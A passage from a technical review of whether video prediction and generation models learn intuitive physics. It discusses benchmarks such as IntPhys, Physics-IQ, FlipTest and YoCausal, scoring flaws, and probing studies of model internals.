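On the original IntPhys, Hunyuan's error under LikePhys was 30.5 per cent, and the other eight models that Yuan and colleagues tested there had errors between 43.6 and 51.1 per cent. V-JEPA's error on IntPhys is about 2 per cent, but the two methods measure different things. A poor ranking also doesn't prove that a generator lacks the information needed to tell possible videos from impossible ones. The large Wan model, for example, was at chance on IntPhys, but in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained probes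 on the small Wan model's internal activity that classified 81 per cent of single videos correctly, averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel. Probes trained on the compressed video that enters the network were right 50 per cent of the time. InfLevel's rules forbid this kind of training, so the probe result isn't comparable with an untrained preference either.

### Does V-JEPA show that core knowledge need not be built in?

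Garrido and colleagues are right that V-JEPA passes IntPhys without the built-in object representations that the results of ADEPT and PLATO had made seem necessary. But they conclude more broadly that a general learning method can acquire an understanding of intuitive physics, so nobody needs to hardwire core knowledge.

Other evidence suggests that a network can learn that objects don't jump from place to place. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a small latent predictor whose error rose when an object teleported in three simple simulated environments. Hristov and colleagues found that this model's error also rises when an object changes colour, so the rise is not specific to physics.

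But V-JEPA has demonstrably learned to be sensitive only to some violations in simple scenes, which is less than core knowledge. Spelke and colleagues' principle of continuity covers both solidity and connected paths, but training reliably improved V-JEPA's performance only on connected paths. Infants are already sensitive to solidity at two and a half months.

The order of V-JEPA's strengths also differs from the order in which infants develop expectations about objects. Its highest score on GRASP was for support, and it did better on gravity than on continuity. Infants show expectations of continuity and solidity at least as early as expectations of support, and they failed Spelke's test of gravity at an age when they passed her test of solidity. This comparison is rough because GRASP's tests vary in difficulty and in how well their videos are matched, but it gives no reason to think that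 V-JEPA learned what infants know.

V-JEPA 2 trained on a much larger collection of videos but has so far shown little sign of understanding solidity, although more video might still help. On the solidity videos of *IntPhys 2*, it scored 46 per cent with a fixed camera and 59 per cent with a moving one, while people scored at least 95 per cent on both.

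## Do the videos that models generate follow physics?

Most researchers test video generators on the videos they produce, rather than on how they rank finished clips. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 physical experiments and had generators predict how each one would continue. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, covers solids, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. In one experiment, dominoes topple along a row with a rubber duck in the middle. The dominoes beyond the duck should stay upright, but a model that merely imitates typical domino videos will show them all falling.

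The researchers filmed every experiment twice from each of three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A generator receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of that clip, usually with a short description of the scene. It then generates the next five seconds.

Because the camera never moves, a program can find movement by checking which pixels change. It compares the region where things move in the real video, A, with the region where they move in the generated one, B:

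overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Motamed and colleagues use four measures to compare generated videos with real ones. The first compares where movement happens. If a real ball and a generated ball each cross 100 pixels, but only 50 of those pixels are the same, the overlap is 50/150, or 33 per cent. The second measure compares where and when movement happens, and the third compares where and how much. The fourth is the squared difference between the pixels of the two videos. Motamed and colleagues combine the four into a single score, scaled so that a second film of the same experiment would get 100. They need this scaling because even two real films differ, and their regions of movement overlap by only 68 per cent on average.

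VideoPoet scored highest of the first eight systems, with 29.5 when it received three seconds of video. Sora came last with 10.0. In 200 comparisons between a real video and a generated one, people judged the generated one more plausible only three times.

### Do realistic videos have better physics?

To measure realism separately, Motamed and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of videos, one real and one generated, and asked which was generated. Gemini had the most trouble with Sora's videos, identifying them only 55.6 per cent of the time. Sora was therefore the most realistic model by this measure, but it had the worst physics score. Across the eight systems, the correlation between realism and physics scores was −0.46, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). They conclude that physical understanding is "unrelated to visual realism".

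That conclusion is too strong for eight data points, since a correlation across so few must reach about 0.71 in either direction to be statistically significant. The correlation is also negative only because of Sora. Among the other seven systems, it is about +0.2. Sora lost points partly because it kept cutting to new shots, which is a failure to follow instructions rather than a physics error. The data do show that a model can generate realistic-looking videos and still predict badly.

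### Newer scores, and what they measure

Scores have roughly doubled since then. *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its newest world models, gives Cosmos3-Super a score of 43.8 from a single frame and 59.7 from three seconds of video, compared with best scores of 22.8 and 29.5 in the original study. Cosmos3-Super reaches 48.9 and 63.4 when a separate model picks the best of several attempts.

Some of the original scores reflected faults in the benchmark. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that 69 of the 198 test videos had unclear or incorrect descriptions. In 59 videos, the program detected movement that was not part of the physical effect, such as a turning platform. They corrected both problems and gave every video equal weight. When they scored six models on both versions, four of the 15 pairs changed order, and Wan 2.2 dropped from first place to third.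 Grok Imagine Video came first on the new version with a score of 34.8.

Sora 2 scored 40.6 in October 2025 but 15.7 in April 2026 with the same descriptions. More detailed instructions, which reduced unwanted camera movement, raised the score to 26.5. A low score can therefore result from camera movement, even if the objects behaved correctly.

*StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reported that the highest score from a single image among 17 models in September 2026 was 45.5 on the corrected version. In October, *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reported 45.1 for a model that received video.

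But a model can raise its Physics-IQ score by generating worse videos. The generator CogVideoX scores higher after 2 denoising steps than after 50, although in the two-step videos moving objects are smeared and stop too early. *What One Sample Cannot See* (Li and Wang, 2026) traces this to Physics-IQ comparing one generated video with one film of the experiment, even when the experiment could have turned out differently.

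Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll one metre left or one metre right. A faithful model generates each outcome half the time, so its squared error is 0 when it matches the real video and 4 when it doesn't, or 2 on average. A model that always puts a blurred ball in the middle, where the real ball never ends up, scores better because its squared error is always 1.

Li and Wang show that the same problem affects every part of the Physics-IQ score:

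average d(X, y) = K + ½ · average d(X, X′)

Here X and X′ are two videos the model generates from the same start, y is the film, and d is the distance between two videos. K measures how badly the model's whole range of predictions fits the film. The second term depends only on how much the model's videos differ from each other, so a model can improve its score by making them more alike, whatever the film shows. The measures of movement also reward stillness. If a model's best prediction of a movement would overlap with the real one by 30 per cent, the model scores better by generating no movement when movement is less than 77 per cent likely.

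To remove this incentive, Li and Wang generate at least two videos per scene, subtract the second term, and replace the squared pixel error with an error measure that distinguishes a blur from a range of sharp outcomes. All five models they tested did worse on the corrected score with two steps. CogVideoX's corrected score fell from 0.737 to 0.607, while its original score rose from 0.301 to 0.356. The original score alone therefore can't rule out blur as the explanation for the recent gains on Physics-IQ, though these results don't show that it is.

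### Ratings and measurements

Other benchmarks ask people or vision-language models to rate a generated video without comparing it with real footage. In *VideoPhy-2* (2025), for example, Bansal, Peng and colleagues had people rate videos of 200 kinds of action. On the hardest prompts, only 22 per cent of the best model's videos both matched the prompt and followed physical common sense.

Ratings do not reward blur the way Physics-IQ does. Li and Wang note that the generator Open-Sora scores higher with more denoising steps on PhyWorldBench, which uses ratings. But a judge who sees only a plausible video cannot tell whether it shows what would have happened in that scene.

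Automatic judges can also get quantities wrong. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on more than 3,300 questions about videos, all with numerical answers. The models often sounded plausible but got the numbers wrong, and they relied more on remembered facts than on the video. A judge built on such a model might notice a ball falling upwards but miss one that falls too slowly.

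*WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how fast falling objects accelerate in generated videos. A program tracks the object, fits a curve to its path and calculates its acceleration. On films of real free fall, this method gives 9.78 metres per second squared, close to the true value of 9.81. When models continued simulated scenes of free fall, objects accelerated at an average of 5.8 in Kling 3.0's videos and 1.2 in Runway Gen-4.5's. Cosmos-2.5 came closest with 10.5, but its results varied widely from one video to the next. The paths usually had the right shape, a straight drop or a parabola.

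Slow playback could partly explain the low accelerations. A correct fall shown at half speed has a quarter of the proper acceleration, about 2.5 m/s². Models that start from a single frame are especially prone to this error, because one frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. But slow playback cannot explain CogVideoX's slightly negative average, which means that objects accelerated upwards on average.

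It also can't explain the results for liquids. Upadhyay and colleagues had models generate videos of a steel ball sinking through glycerine, corn syrup or honey. The honey was about 12 times as viscous as the glycerine, yet most models barely distinguished the liquids. The models did better with friction, and most gave rubber more of it than plastic.

### FlipTest: does the outcome change when it should?

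If a benchmark scores each video separately, a generator that makes every box fall off every table will look competent in all the scenes where the box should fall. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, therefore check whether the outcome changes when a small change in the first frame should change it. They tested 11 video models on their benchmark, FlipTest, which has 1,680 first frames.

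In every task, a physical margin, m, decides the outcome, y:

y = 1 if m > 0, and y = 0 otherwise

In one task, a box sits at the edge of a desk, and m is the distance of its centre of mass past the edge. The box stays when m is −2.9 cm and falls when m is 2.9 cm. Frames of these two cases form a boundary pair, because they show the same scene from the same camera and differ only in which side of the boundary the box is on. In other tasks, the model must show whether a ball fits through a pipe, whether a stack of blocks collapses, or which way a seesaw tips. The prompt lists the possible outcomes without hinting at which is correct.

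**Pairs.** Luo and colleagues built 300 boundary pairs, half of them simulated and half showing realistic scenes. A model solves a pair only if it generates the correct outcome for both frames:

pair accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ(s⁻) = y(s⁻)] · 1[ŷ(s⁺) = y(s⁺)]

N is the number of pairs, s⁻ and s⁺ are the two starting scenes, and ŷ is the outcome that the model generates. Tossing a coin for each starting scene would solve 25 per cent of pairs with two possible outcomes, and always giving the same answer would solve none.

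**Matched controls.** A model might also solve some pairs by reacting to any change in the picture. To check for this, Luo and colleagues placed the box, or whatever decides the outcome, in four equally spaced positions with margins −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ. Each step is the same size, but only the middle one crosses the boundary. They then calculated

selective sensitivity = CFR − SFR

CFR is how often the generated outcome changes at the middle step, and SFR is how often it changes at the two outer steps. A model that changed its outcome at 40 per cent of middle steps and 40 per cent of outer steps would have a selective sensitivity of 0, and a perfect model would score 1.

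For four of the simulated tasks, they also ran sweeps, moving the quantity that decides the outcome across the boundary through 30 closely spaced positions per scene. In a perfect model's videos, the box would stay put at every position before the boundary and fall at every position after it. If a model's boundary were slightly off, the box would start falling too early or too late in the sweep.

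FlipTest thus applies the matched design of Hristov and colleagues' platform experiment to generated videos.

Two vision-language models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged which outcome each generated video showed, without access to the correct answer. They were supposed to label a video unclear if the box duplicated itself or flew upwards. In the pair test, a video counted as correct only if both judges said it showed the right outcome.

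### Why the models score below chance

The best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3 per cent of the realistic pairs and 5.3 per cent of the simulated ones, averaging 18.3 per cent. No other model solved more than 5.3 per cent of the simulated pairs, and the lowest average was 5.7 per cent.

Adding up the results for all 11 models shows where the failures come from. Each column contains 1,650 attempts at a pair:

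| Result | Simulated | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes correct | 60 (4%) | 307 (19%) |
| Same outcome for both frames | 857 (52%) | 912 (55%) |
| Different outcomes, but not the correct ones | 42 (3%) | 55 (3%) |
| Unclear video, or judges disagreed | 691 (42%) | 376 (23%) |

The most common failure is that a model generates the same outcome for both scenes in a pair. Suppose it makes the box fall with probability q, wherever the box is. It will then solve a pair with probability q(1 − q), which is 25 per cent if q is one half and lower otherwise. If the box falls nine times out of ten, the probability is 9 per cent. A model that ignores the box's position and favours one outcome will therefore score below the 25 per cent expected from coin tosses, even if it doesn't have the physics backwards.

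Unclear videos also lower the scores, because they count as wrong. If we leave out every pair with an unclear video or a disagreement, the models solve 24 per cent of the realistic pairs, which is about the level of guessing, but only 6 per cent of the simulated ones. So the strict scoring cannot explain the results in simulation.

The table also contains some evidence in the models' favour. They seldom generated two different outcomes for a realistic pair, but when they clearly did, the outcomes were correct in 307 of 362 cases (85 per cent). For simulated pairs, they were correct in 60 of 102 cases (59 per cent).

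Luo and colleagues think that realistic pictures offer familiar cues. Some of these pairs differ in more than a few millimetres. In one task, a brush is either loaded with paint or clean. In another, a hand holds either a small cup above a large one or a large cup above a small one. The models solved 53 per cent of these pairs on average, compared with 4.5 per cent when an object lay near the edge of a table.

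Only 59 of the 300 realistic frames in FlipTest come from filmed events. The other 241 are edited photographs or staged synthetic images, and Luo and colleagues set the correct answers when they made these images instead of observing them. This hardly matters for a cup that is too big for another cup, but it makes the realistic half of FlipTest less of a test against the real world than it may seem.

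The control results are less favourable to the models. Selective sensitivity ranged from −0.07 to +0.07, and every model's 95 per cent confidence interval included zero. In the sweeps of three video models, the event was at most 6 percentage points more likely on the side of the boundary where it should happen than on the other side. Even when the box was well over the edge, the models mostly generated their usual outcome for that task.

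Neither size nor specialised training helped much. Cosmos3-Super, which NVIDIA built for robots and other physical systems, averaged 13.7 per cent, while Wan 2.2, a general video generator, averaged 14.0 per cent.

### Can't they see the difference, or can't they draw it?

Gemini 3.6 Flash's text answers suggest that the decisive detail is large enough to see in FlipTest's first frames, which the test needs to be fair. Given the same frames, Gemini changed its answer at 61 per cent of the middle steps in the controls and only 15 per cent of the outer ones, so its selective sensitivity was 0.46.

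Luo and colleagues then gave the frames to a stronger vision-language model, Gemini 4 Argon. When it answered directly, it solved 87.3 per cent of the realistic pairs but only 74.2 per cent of the sweep frames, and most of its errors were close to the boundary. When it first wrote a program to measure the image, it solved 93.3 per cent of the pairs and more than 99 per cent of the sweep frames, which shows that the frames contain the information needed to answer. Adding a physics simulator changed its answer in only 4 of 761 cases.

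To test whether the video models could draw the right outcome, Luo and colleagues stated it in the prompt. They wrote that the box falls, instead of that it either stays or falls. Gemini Omni Flash's score rose from 18.3 to 73.7 per cent, and every other model also improved substantially. This test was more lenient because it used one judge instead of two, but only slightly. With a single judge, Gemini Omni Flash's original score on realistic pairs would have been 34.7 per cent instead of 31.3.

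This result also suggests that the judges did not often mark correct outcomes as wrong. If they had, the models would have scored badly even when the prompt contained the answer. This was a concern because Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the same label as a person for only 79 per cent of a sample of 600 videos.

Luo and colleagues conclude that video models fail mainly at reading the physical state of the scene, and secondarily at rendering. The evidence for the rendering failure is direct, since the best model missed more than a quarter of the pairs even when it was told what to draw. In simulation, it missed about 39 per cent.

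The evidence for the first claim is a little less specific than its wording suggests. To predict whether a box will fall, a model has to locate the box's centre of mass and apply the rule that the box falls if that point is past the edge. Gemini 4 Argon didn't need a simulator because it had already learned such rules. A video model might locate the box accurately but lack the rule. Giving the model the outcome makes both steps unnecessary, so the experiments show that video models fail to work out what will happen, but not which step they fail at.

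FlipTest is also narrow. Its scenes mostly involve rigid objects and a single quantity that decides the outcome, and the model sees only a still image. This design makes the correct answer unambiguous, but it leaves out scenes where the model could use several seconds of earlier motion, which helped on Physics-IQ. Each model also generated only one video per image.

### Time and causes

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *YoCausal*, tested something more basic: whether generators are sensitive to the direction of time, and to causes in particular. They played 1,232 real videos forwards and backwards and compared the two versions for 13 diffusion models. Like LikePhys, YoCausal treats the version with the lower denoising error as the one the model finds more likely. The first measure is the Reverse Surprise Index:

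RSI = share of videos for which L(backwards) > L(forwards)

L is the denoising error, and guessing would give 50 per cent. But a model could do well on this index just by knowing that cars seldom drive backwards. So Xie and colleagues used a vision-language model to separate videos in which one event visibly causes another, such as a hammer shattering a vase, from videos without such an event, such as a car cruising along a road. The second measure, the Causality Cognition Index, is the difference between the two groups:

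CCI = RSI(causal) − RSI(non-causal)

People had an RSI of 79 per cent, with "unknown" answers counted as half right, while the models ranged from 41 to 59 per cent. Of the models, a small version of LTX-Video had the highest RSI, but its CCI was −0.2 percentage points, so it was no more sensitive to reversed causes than to other reversed motion. The large version of Wan 2.1 had the highest CCI of the models, at 5.9 points, compared with 8.7 points for people.

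Wan 2.1 was right on 55 per cent of the causal videos, slightly better than guessing, and on 49 per cent of the others, no better than guessing. People were right on 85 and 76 per cent. Wan 2.1's gap of 6 points is two thirds of people's gap of 9, but that doesn't mean it has two thirds of a person's grasp of causes, because people's high scores left little room for a larger gap.

The denoising error also seems to depend on something besides time and causes. HunyuanVideo's error was lower for the correct direction in 86.5 per cent of the human actions but only 25.8 per cent of the 500 everyday clips. A model insensitive to the direction of time would score near 50 per cent on both. LTX-Video, by contrast, did better on everyday clips than on human actions. Subtracting one group's result from the other's removes such a bias only if it affects both groups equally. Xie and colleagues found that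 the two groups contain similar amounts of motion, which helps, but they could differ in other ways.

YoCausal's ranking of the 13 models seems related to how plausible people find the causes and effects in their videos. Forty people compared generated videos and chose the one with the more plausible causes and effects. Their ranking of the models agreed with YoCausal's on about 83 per cent of pairs. Both rankings may partly reflect general quality, since larger models tended to rank higher on YoCausal. However, YoCausal's ranking had almost no correlation with how attractive the videos looked.

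### The case for the generators

Some researchers think that video generators are starting to reason visually. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues gave Google's Veo 3 an image and a written instruction to carry out in a video. It could do many tasks it was not specifically trained for, such as outlining objects, showing how to use a tool and drawing a path through a maze. It found a valid path through 78 per cent of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14 per cent for its predecessor, Veo 2. Two of the researchers, Priyank Jaini and Robert Geirhos, also helped create Physics-IQ, so the groups behind the two studies overlap.

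The solution to a maze, like the answer to a FlipTest pair, depends on the exact layout of the picture, and a typical-looking path will usually be wrong. Veo 3's success is therefore evidence against the idea that generators can only reproduce familiar footage. But with ten attempts allowed, a model could reach 78 per cent while succeeding on only about one attempt in seven. Occasional success is useful if someone can check the answer, as they can with a maze. It is much less useful for predicting whether a box will fall, because anyone who could pick out the correct video would already know the answer.

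Skill at visual puzzles also doesn't automatically carry over to physics. FlipTest included a version of Wan 2.2 that other researchers had tuned on about 200 kinds of visual reasoning task. The tuned version averaged 14.0 per cent, the same as the original.

Besides mazes, supporters can point out that Physics-IQ scores have doubled and that generators usually draw the right event when the prompt names it. Generators rarely change the outcome in realistic scenes, but the changes they make are mostly correct. This is more than one would expect from a system that had learned only what objects look like. It suggests that generators have learned what many physical events look like and can sometimes recognise the conditions that lead to them, especially familiar ones such as paint on a brush. They do much worse when the outcome depends on a quantity they would have to measure, such as the position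 of a centre of mass or the thickness of a liquid.

Luo and colleagues propose to work around this by having an AI agent measure the scene and predict the outcome, with a simulator if necessary, so that the video model only has to draw it. That might well produce more accurate videos, but their accuracy would no longer be evidence that the video model itself had learned physics.

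## What do the models represent, and would more video help?

When a model generates the wrong outcome, the video alone does not show whether the network lacked the relevant information or failed to use it. Researchers therefore also look for physical quantities in a network's internal activity. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) did this for V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2, and asked whether these networks contain anything like a physics engine. Some cognitive scientists think people judge physical events by running a rough physics engine in their heads. Others think people use separate rules of thumb for different situations.

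### Is there a physics engine inside?

Joseph and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer to tell IntPhys's possible videos from its impossible ones. In V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy stayed near 50 per cent in the early layers and jumped to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle third and then fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAEv2 showed a similar jump, but smaller versions did not show one reliably.

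In simulated videos of a ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds, probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers. They could read its direction only from about a third of the way through the layers, where plausibility also becomes readable. From that point on, a single patch of the video is enough to read the direction, whereas in earlier layers traces of it are scattered over many patches.

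A physics engine stores a few numbers for each object, such as its position and velocity, and applies the same rules to them whatever the task. Joseph and colleagues drew five predictions from this, and none of them held:

| | What a physics engine would do | What the probes found |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Compute it from velocity | Readable as early as velocity |
| Velocity | Store its horizontal and vertical parts | Speed readable early, direction later |
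| Reuse | Use direction to judge plausibility | Direction and plausibility nearly perpendicular |
| Size | Store direction in one or two numbers | Direction spread over 40 to 50 axes |
| Place | Keep each object's motion in one slot | Direction readable from many patches |

Some of these tests are weaker than they look. In the acceleration videos, every ball started from rest and sped up steadily for two thirds of a second, so it covered a distance of ½at². A probe could therefore read the acceleration from how far the ball had moved. Finding acceleration early is weak evidence about whether the network works out velocity first.

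The result on reuse needs some geometry. V-JEPA 2's 300-million-parameter version describes each patch with 1,024 numbers, or a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions. A linear probe reads a quantity along one axis of that space, and several probes together span a subspace. Joseph and colleagues measured how much of the plausibility subspace, B, lies inside the direction subspace, A:

overlap = ‖Q_Aᵀ·Q_B‖² / dim(B)

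Q_A and Q_B contain perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, and the squared bars denote the sum of the squared entries. If A has k dimensions and the two subspaces are unrelated, the expected overlap is k/1,024. At layer 8, k was 136, so the expected overlap was 13.3 per cent, and the measured overlap was 12.9 per cent.

Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network does not reuse direction to compute plausibility. But a physics engine could produce the same result. A vanishing ball is equally impossible whether it was rolling left or right, so an accurate measure of plausibility cannot depend on direction. An engine would use direction earlier, to predict where the ball should be, and would then store the mismatch between the predicted and observed positions separately.

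The number of dimensions that encode direction is also hard to interpret. Joseph and colleagues trained a probe to read direction, removed the axis it used, and repeated this until probes could no longer read direction. They also found units that each respond most to one direction and together cover all directions, much like cells in the primate visual cortex. The code is spread out, but a brain that ran a physics engine would presumably spread each quantity over many cells too.

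A better test of whether the two abilities are separate comes from blocking attention, the mechanism by which one patch takes in information from others. Joseph and colleagues blocked it between nearby patches, nearby moments or both, only in the layers where the abilities emerge. The table gives direction as R², which is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average:

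| Attention blocked between | Direction (R²) | Plausibility (% correct) | Recognising still images (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Nearby patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Nearby moments | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Both, over shorter distances | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

A probe could still largely read direction when accuracy on plausibility fell almost to chance, and that accuracy stayed above chance even when direction was nearly unreadable. So the plausibility reading does not simply follow from the direction a probe can read. This does not rule out an engine, because IntPhys also tests whether objects vanish or change shape, and an engine could detect a change of shape without representing the object's direction of motion.

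A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that any later step uses it. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) points out that a linear probe may also miss information that is present in a form it cannot read.

Joseph and colleagues tried changing the direction code. When they shifted V-JEPA 2's activity along all the direction axes at once, the new direction decoded by a probe was within half a degree of the target. Shifting it along a single axis left an error of more than 80 degrees. But they checked only the probe's output, so they didn't test whether V-JEPA 2 then predicted a different path for the ball.

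### What diffusion generators contain

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, ran that missing test on generators. They simulated 200 videos each of a rolling ball, colliding balls and a thrown ball, added noise, and passed them through Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They then trained probes on the networks' activity and, for comparison, on the input.

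Gravity is their most informative quantity because no single frame shows it. Probes predicted gravity with an R² of only 0.07 to 0.12 from one moment of the clean compressed video, but 0.41 to 0.81 from the networks' activity at the same moment, so the generators must have combined information from several moments. This largely meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition that the same simple probe should fail on the raw input. The result for speed and direction is less impressive because probes can read both from the clean video, so a network that removes noise well would recover them anyway.

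Kneifl and colleagues then chose random starting points from which a generator makes the ball roll left, and shifted the generator's activity towards "right" in the early, noisy steps of generation. This reversed the ball's direction more often than a prompt stating that the ball rolls right. The prompt worked in 30 per cent of cases for Wan and in under 5 per cent for the other two generators. Shifting the activity towards "left" never reversed the direction. So the generators use this information, at least for the direction of a single rolling ball. The method did not work for other quantities.

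Kneifl and colleagues also tested the probes in scenes that looked different, for example with a drinks can in place of the ball. After they rescaled the probes' readings using ten videos of each new scene, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, compared with 0.98 in the original scenes. For Open-Sora it fell from 0.84 to 0.30, although its probes had done nearly as well as the others' on most quantities in the original scenes. A probe that works only in the scenes it was trained on may be relying on features specific to those scenes.

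Kneifl and colleagues stress that their probes detect the physical states a model represents, not the laws it applies. A generator might track a ball's velocity correctly and still apply the wrong rule when the ball hits another. That would be consistent with FlipTest, where models generate familiar outcomes even when the first frame contains the information they need to generate the correct ones.

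Researchers disagree about whether generators contain more physical information than encoders such as V-JEPA. Esmati and colleagues' probes classified 81 per cent of single videos correctly from the small Wan model's activity and 71 per cent from V-JEPA 2's. However, these figures are averages over each network's layers, which puts V-JEPA 2 at a disadvantage if the first third of its layers contains almost nothing the probes can read.

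Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, found the opposite order. On IntPhys 2, they counted a scene as correct only if a probe rated both possible videos above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. With a probe that can compare different moments, VideoMAE was right on 74 per cent of scenes, V-JEPA 2 on 66 per cent and the generator LTX-Video on 48 per cent. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 51 test scenes and V-JEPA 2's score varied by about 12 points between training runs of the probe. But all three results are well above chance, while surprise scores on the same benchmark are barely above it. The networks therefore contain relevant information that their surprise scores do not reflect, although the probes needed labelled examples to find it.

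Esmati and colleagues also tested where in the network the information matters by adding noise to one block of the small Wan model at a time during generation. Plausibility was easiest to read around block 22 of 30, but the videos became least plausible when noise was added to blocks 3 to 5. Noise in an early block passes through all the later ones, so the signal around block 22 may still affect the video. However, the layer where plausibility is easiest to read is a poor guide to which layers determine what happens in the video.

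### Between the training examples and beyond them

In 2024, Kang and colleagues found that their small generators predicted motion well only inside the training range. Wide gaps within that range also caused errors. A model trained only on very slow and very fast balls tended to speed up or slow down a medium-speed ball until it resembled one of the two groups. As the researchers narrowed the gap, the model began to predict the missing speeds correctly. For collisions, they removed blocks of speed combinations from the training videos. The model predicted these collisions well when other training examples surrounded the missing block, but not when the block lay beyond them all. A system that interpolates between examples would behave this way, whereas one that had learned conservation of momentum would predict the collisions correctly wherever the gap was.

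The results were more hopeful for new combinations of familiar objects. The share of implausible videos fell from 67 per cent with 6 combinations in training to 18 per cent with 30 and 10 per cent with 60. Kang and colleagues infer that variety matters more than volume, but the number of training videos also rose tenfold.

Later work on large generators has found similar weaknesses. *Apple-π* (2026) is a benchmark that tests video models on laws such as gravity and momentum, singly and together. It reports that the models generally do worse when several laws apply in turn, because each law has to start from the state the previous one produced. They also do worse on real footage than on simulated scenes governed by the same laws.

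Probes give more favourable results. Esmati and colleagues gave three large generators Kang and colleagues' videos of a thrown ball, and could read the ball's initial speed from the generators' activity with an R² of 0.88 or more. But the generators had the complete video, so this shows that they can represent a speed present in the video, not that they can continue the motion at that speed. Kneifl and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because their new scenes changed the objects, background and camera angle but did not test whether the probes work for speeds beyond the training range.

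### A child's view of the world

Infants form expectations about objects without watching a million hours of video, so perhaps models need different video and not more of it. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested this with SAYCam, a collection of 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They trained a V-JEPA model on it and compared it on IntPhys 2 with three existing models:

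| Model | Training video | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 0.50 |
| VideoMAE | The same head-camera collection | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of instructional videos | 0.54 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.73 million hours, mostly from the internet | 0.52 |

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough.

Their results fit that conclusion but do not test it well. Every model scored close to chance, so the benchmark cannot show whether one learned more than another. The choice of settings can also affect scores more than the data did here. The IntPhys 2 paper reports 57.5 per cent for a version of V-JEPA 2, using the best of several runs. Garrido and colleagues found that the kind of video made a large difference on the easier IntPhys, where models can score well.

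Su and colleagues note that SAYCam is far smaller than the visual experience of the children who recorded it. That is true of toddlers, but infants already react to violations of solidity at two and a half months, when they have had only about 600 hours of visual experience if they are awake for eight hours a day. If they learn about solidity from sight alone, they do so from roughly as much visual input as SAYCam contains, and with a much better learning method than V-JEPA's. Otherwise, they also rely on something else, such as their own movements or innate expectations.

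### Is prediction in a learned space enough?

Garrido and colleagues think that models can learn intuitive physics from video by a general method, predicting in a learned space. V-JEPA's success on IntPhys is the best evidence for this, particularly because small models and small collections of video were enough.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking JEPA*, add that the details of V-JEPA's training are not essential. They replaced its constantly changing target encoder with a frozen one that had learned to rebuild missing pixels, and trained a second network to predict the frozen encoder's summaries. The second network was also sensitive to violations of intuitive physics. It scored 74.9 per cent at recognising actions from their motion, compared with 68.2 per cent for a V-JEPA 2 of the same size trained on the same 3.6 million videos. The published V-JEPA 2, with about six times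 as many training samples, scored 73.7 per cent, so for this skill the better method helped at least as much as more data.

Larger generators mostly ranked videos better on LikePhys, which is also some evidence for the view that scale will solve the problem. But V-JEPA 2 remains near chance on IntPhys 2 after training on a million hours of video, Punzo and colleagues found no consistent gain from larger networks, and size made little difference on FlipTest. More video might fill gaps between training examples, as it did for Kang and colleagues. It is less likely to help with rare events and exact quantities, because no set of videos will cover every combination.

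### Do models need to act?

Su and colleagues suspect that children learn physics partly by comparing their own movements with what they see, and that models need data on actions and motion as well as video. According to *World Models*, perhaps the most consequential open question is whether passively observed video can produce a true model of an environment or whether this takes interaction.

There is a good argument for learning through interaction. By pushing a box, a learner can find out what the push changes and how heavy the box is, rather than only seeing what tends to happen together. It can also choose an experiment to settle its uncertainty instead of waiting for a suitable video. But internet videos show plenty of people pushing boxes, so a passive learner can still watch others intervene.

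Evidence from infants counts against the strongest version of this view. Infants react to violations of continuity and solidity months before they can reach for objects skilfully, so they cannot need much practice handling objects to form those expectations. But they do move their eyes and heads and feel things touch them, which a video model does not. Su and colleagues hypothesize that action data helps. To test this, researchers would have to train the same model on the same scenes with and without a record of the actions.

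### Do objects have to be built in?

ADEPT and PLATO, whose designers built in the division of a scene into separate objects, passed tests that networks without it failed. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) makes the related criticism that today's generators have no explicit state, meaning a separate record of the scene that the model updates from moment to moment.

V-JEPA's success on IntPhys weakens the case for building a notion of objects into models, and so does a result from Kneifl and colleagues. In their video generators, a probe read physical quantities better from the 1 to 2 per cent of patches on and around an object than from the whole picture, although nobody had specified what an object was. However, the scenes were uncluttered and contained only a few rigid objects. Storing a ball's speed in the patches around it also doesn't show that a network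 can keep track of the ball behind a screen.

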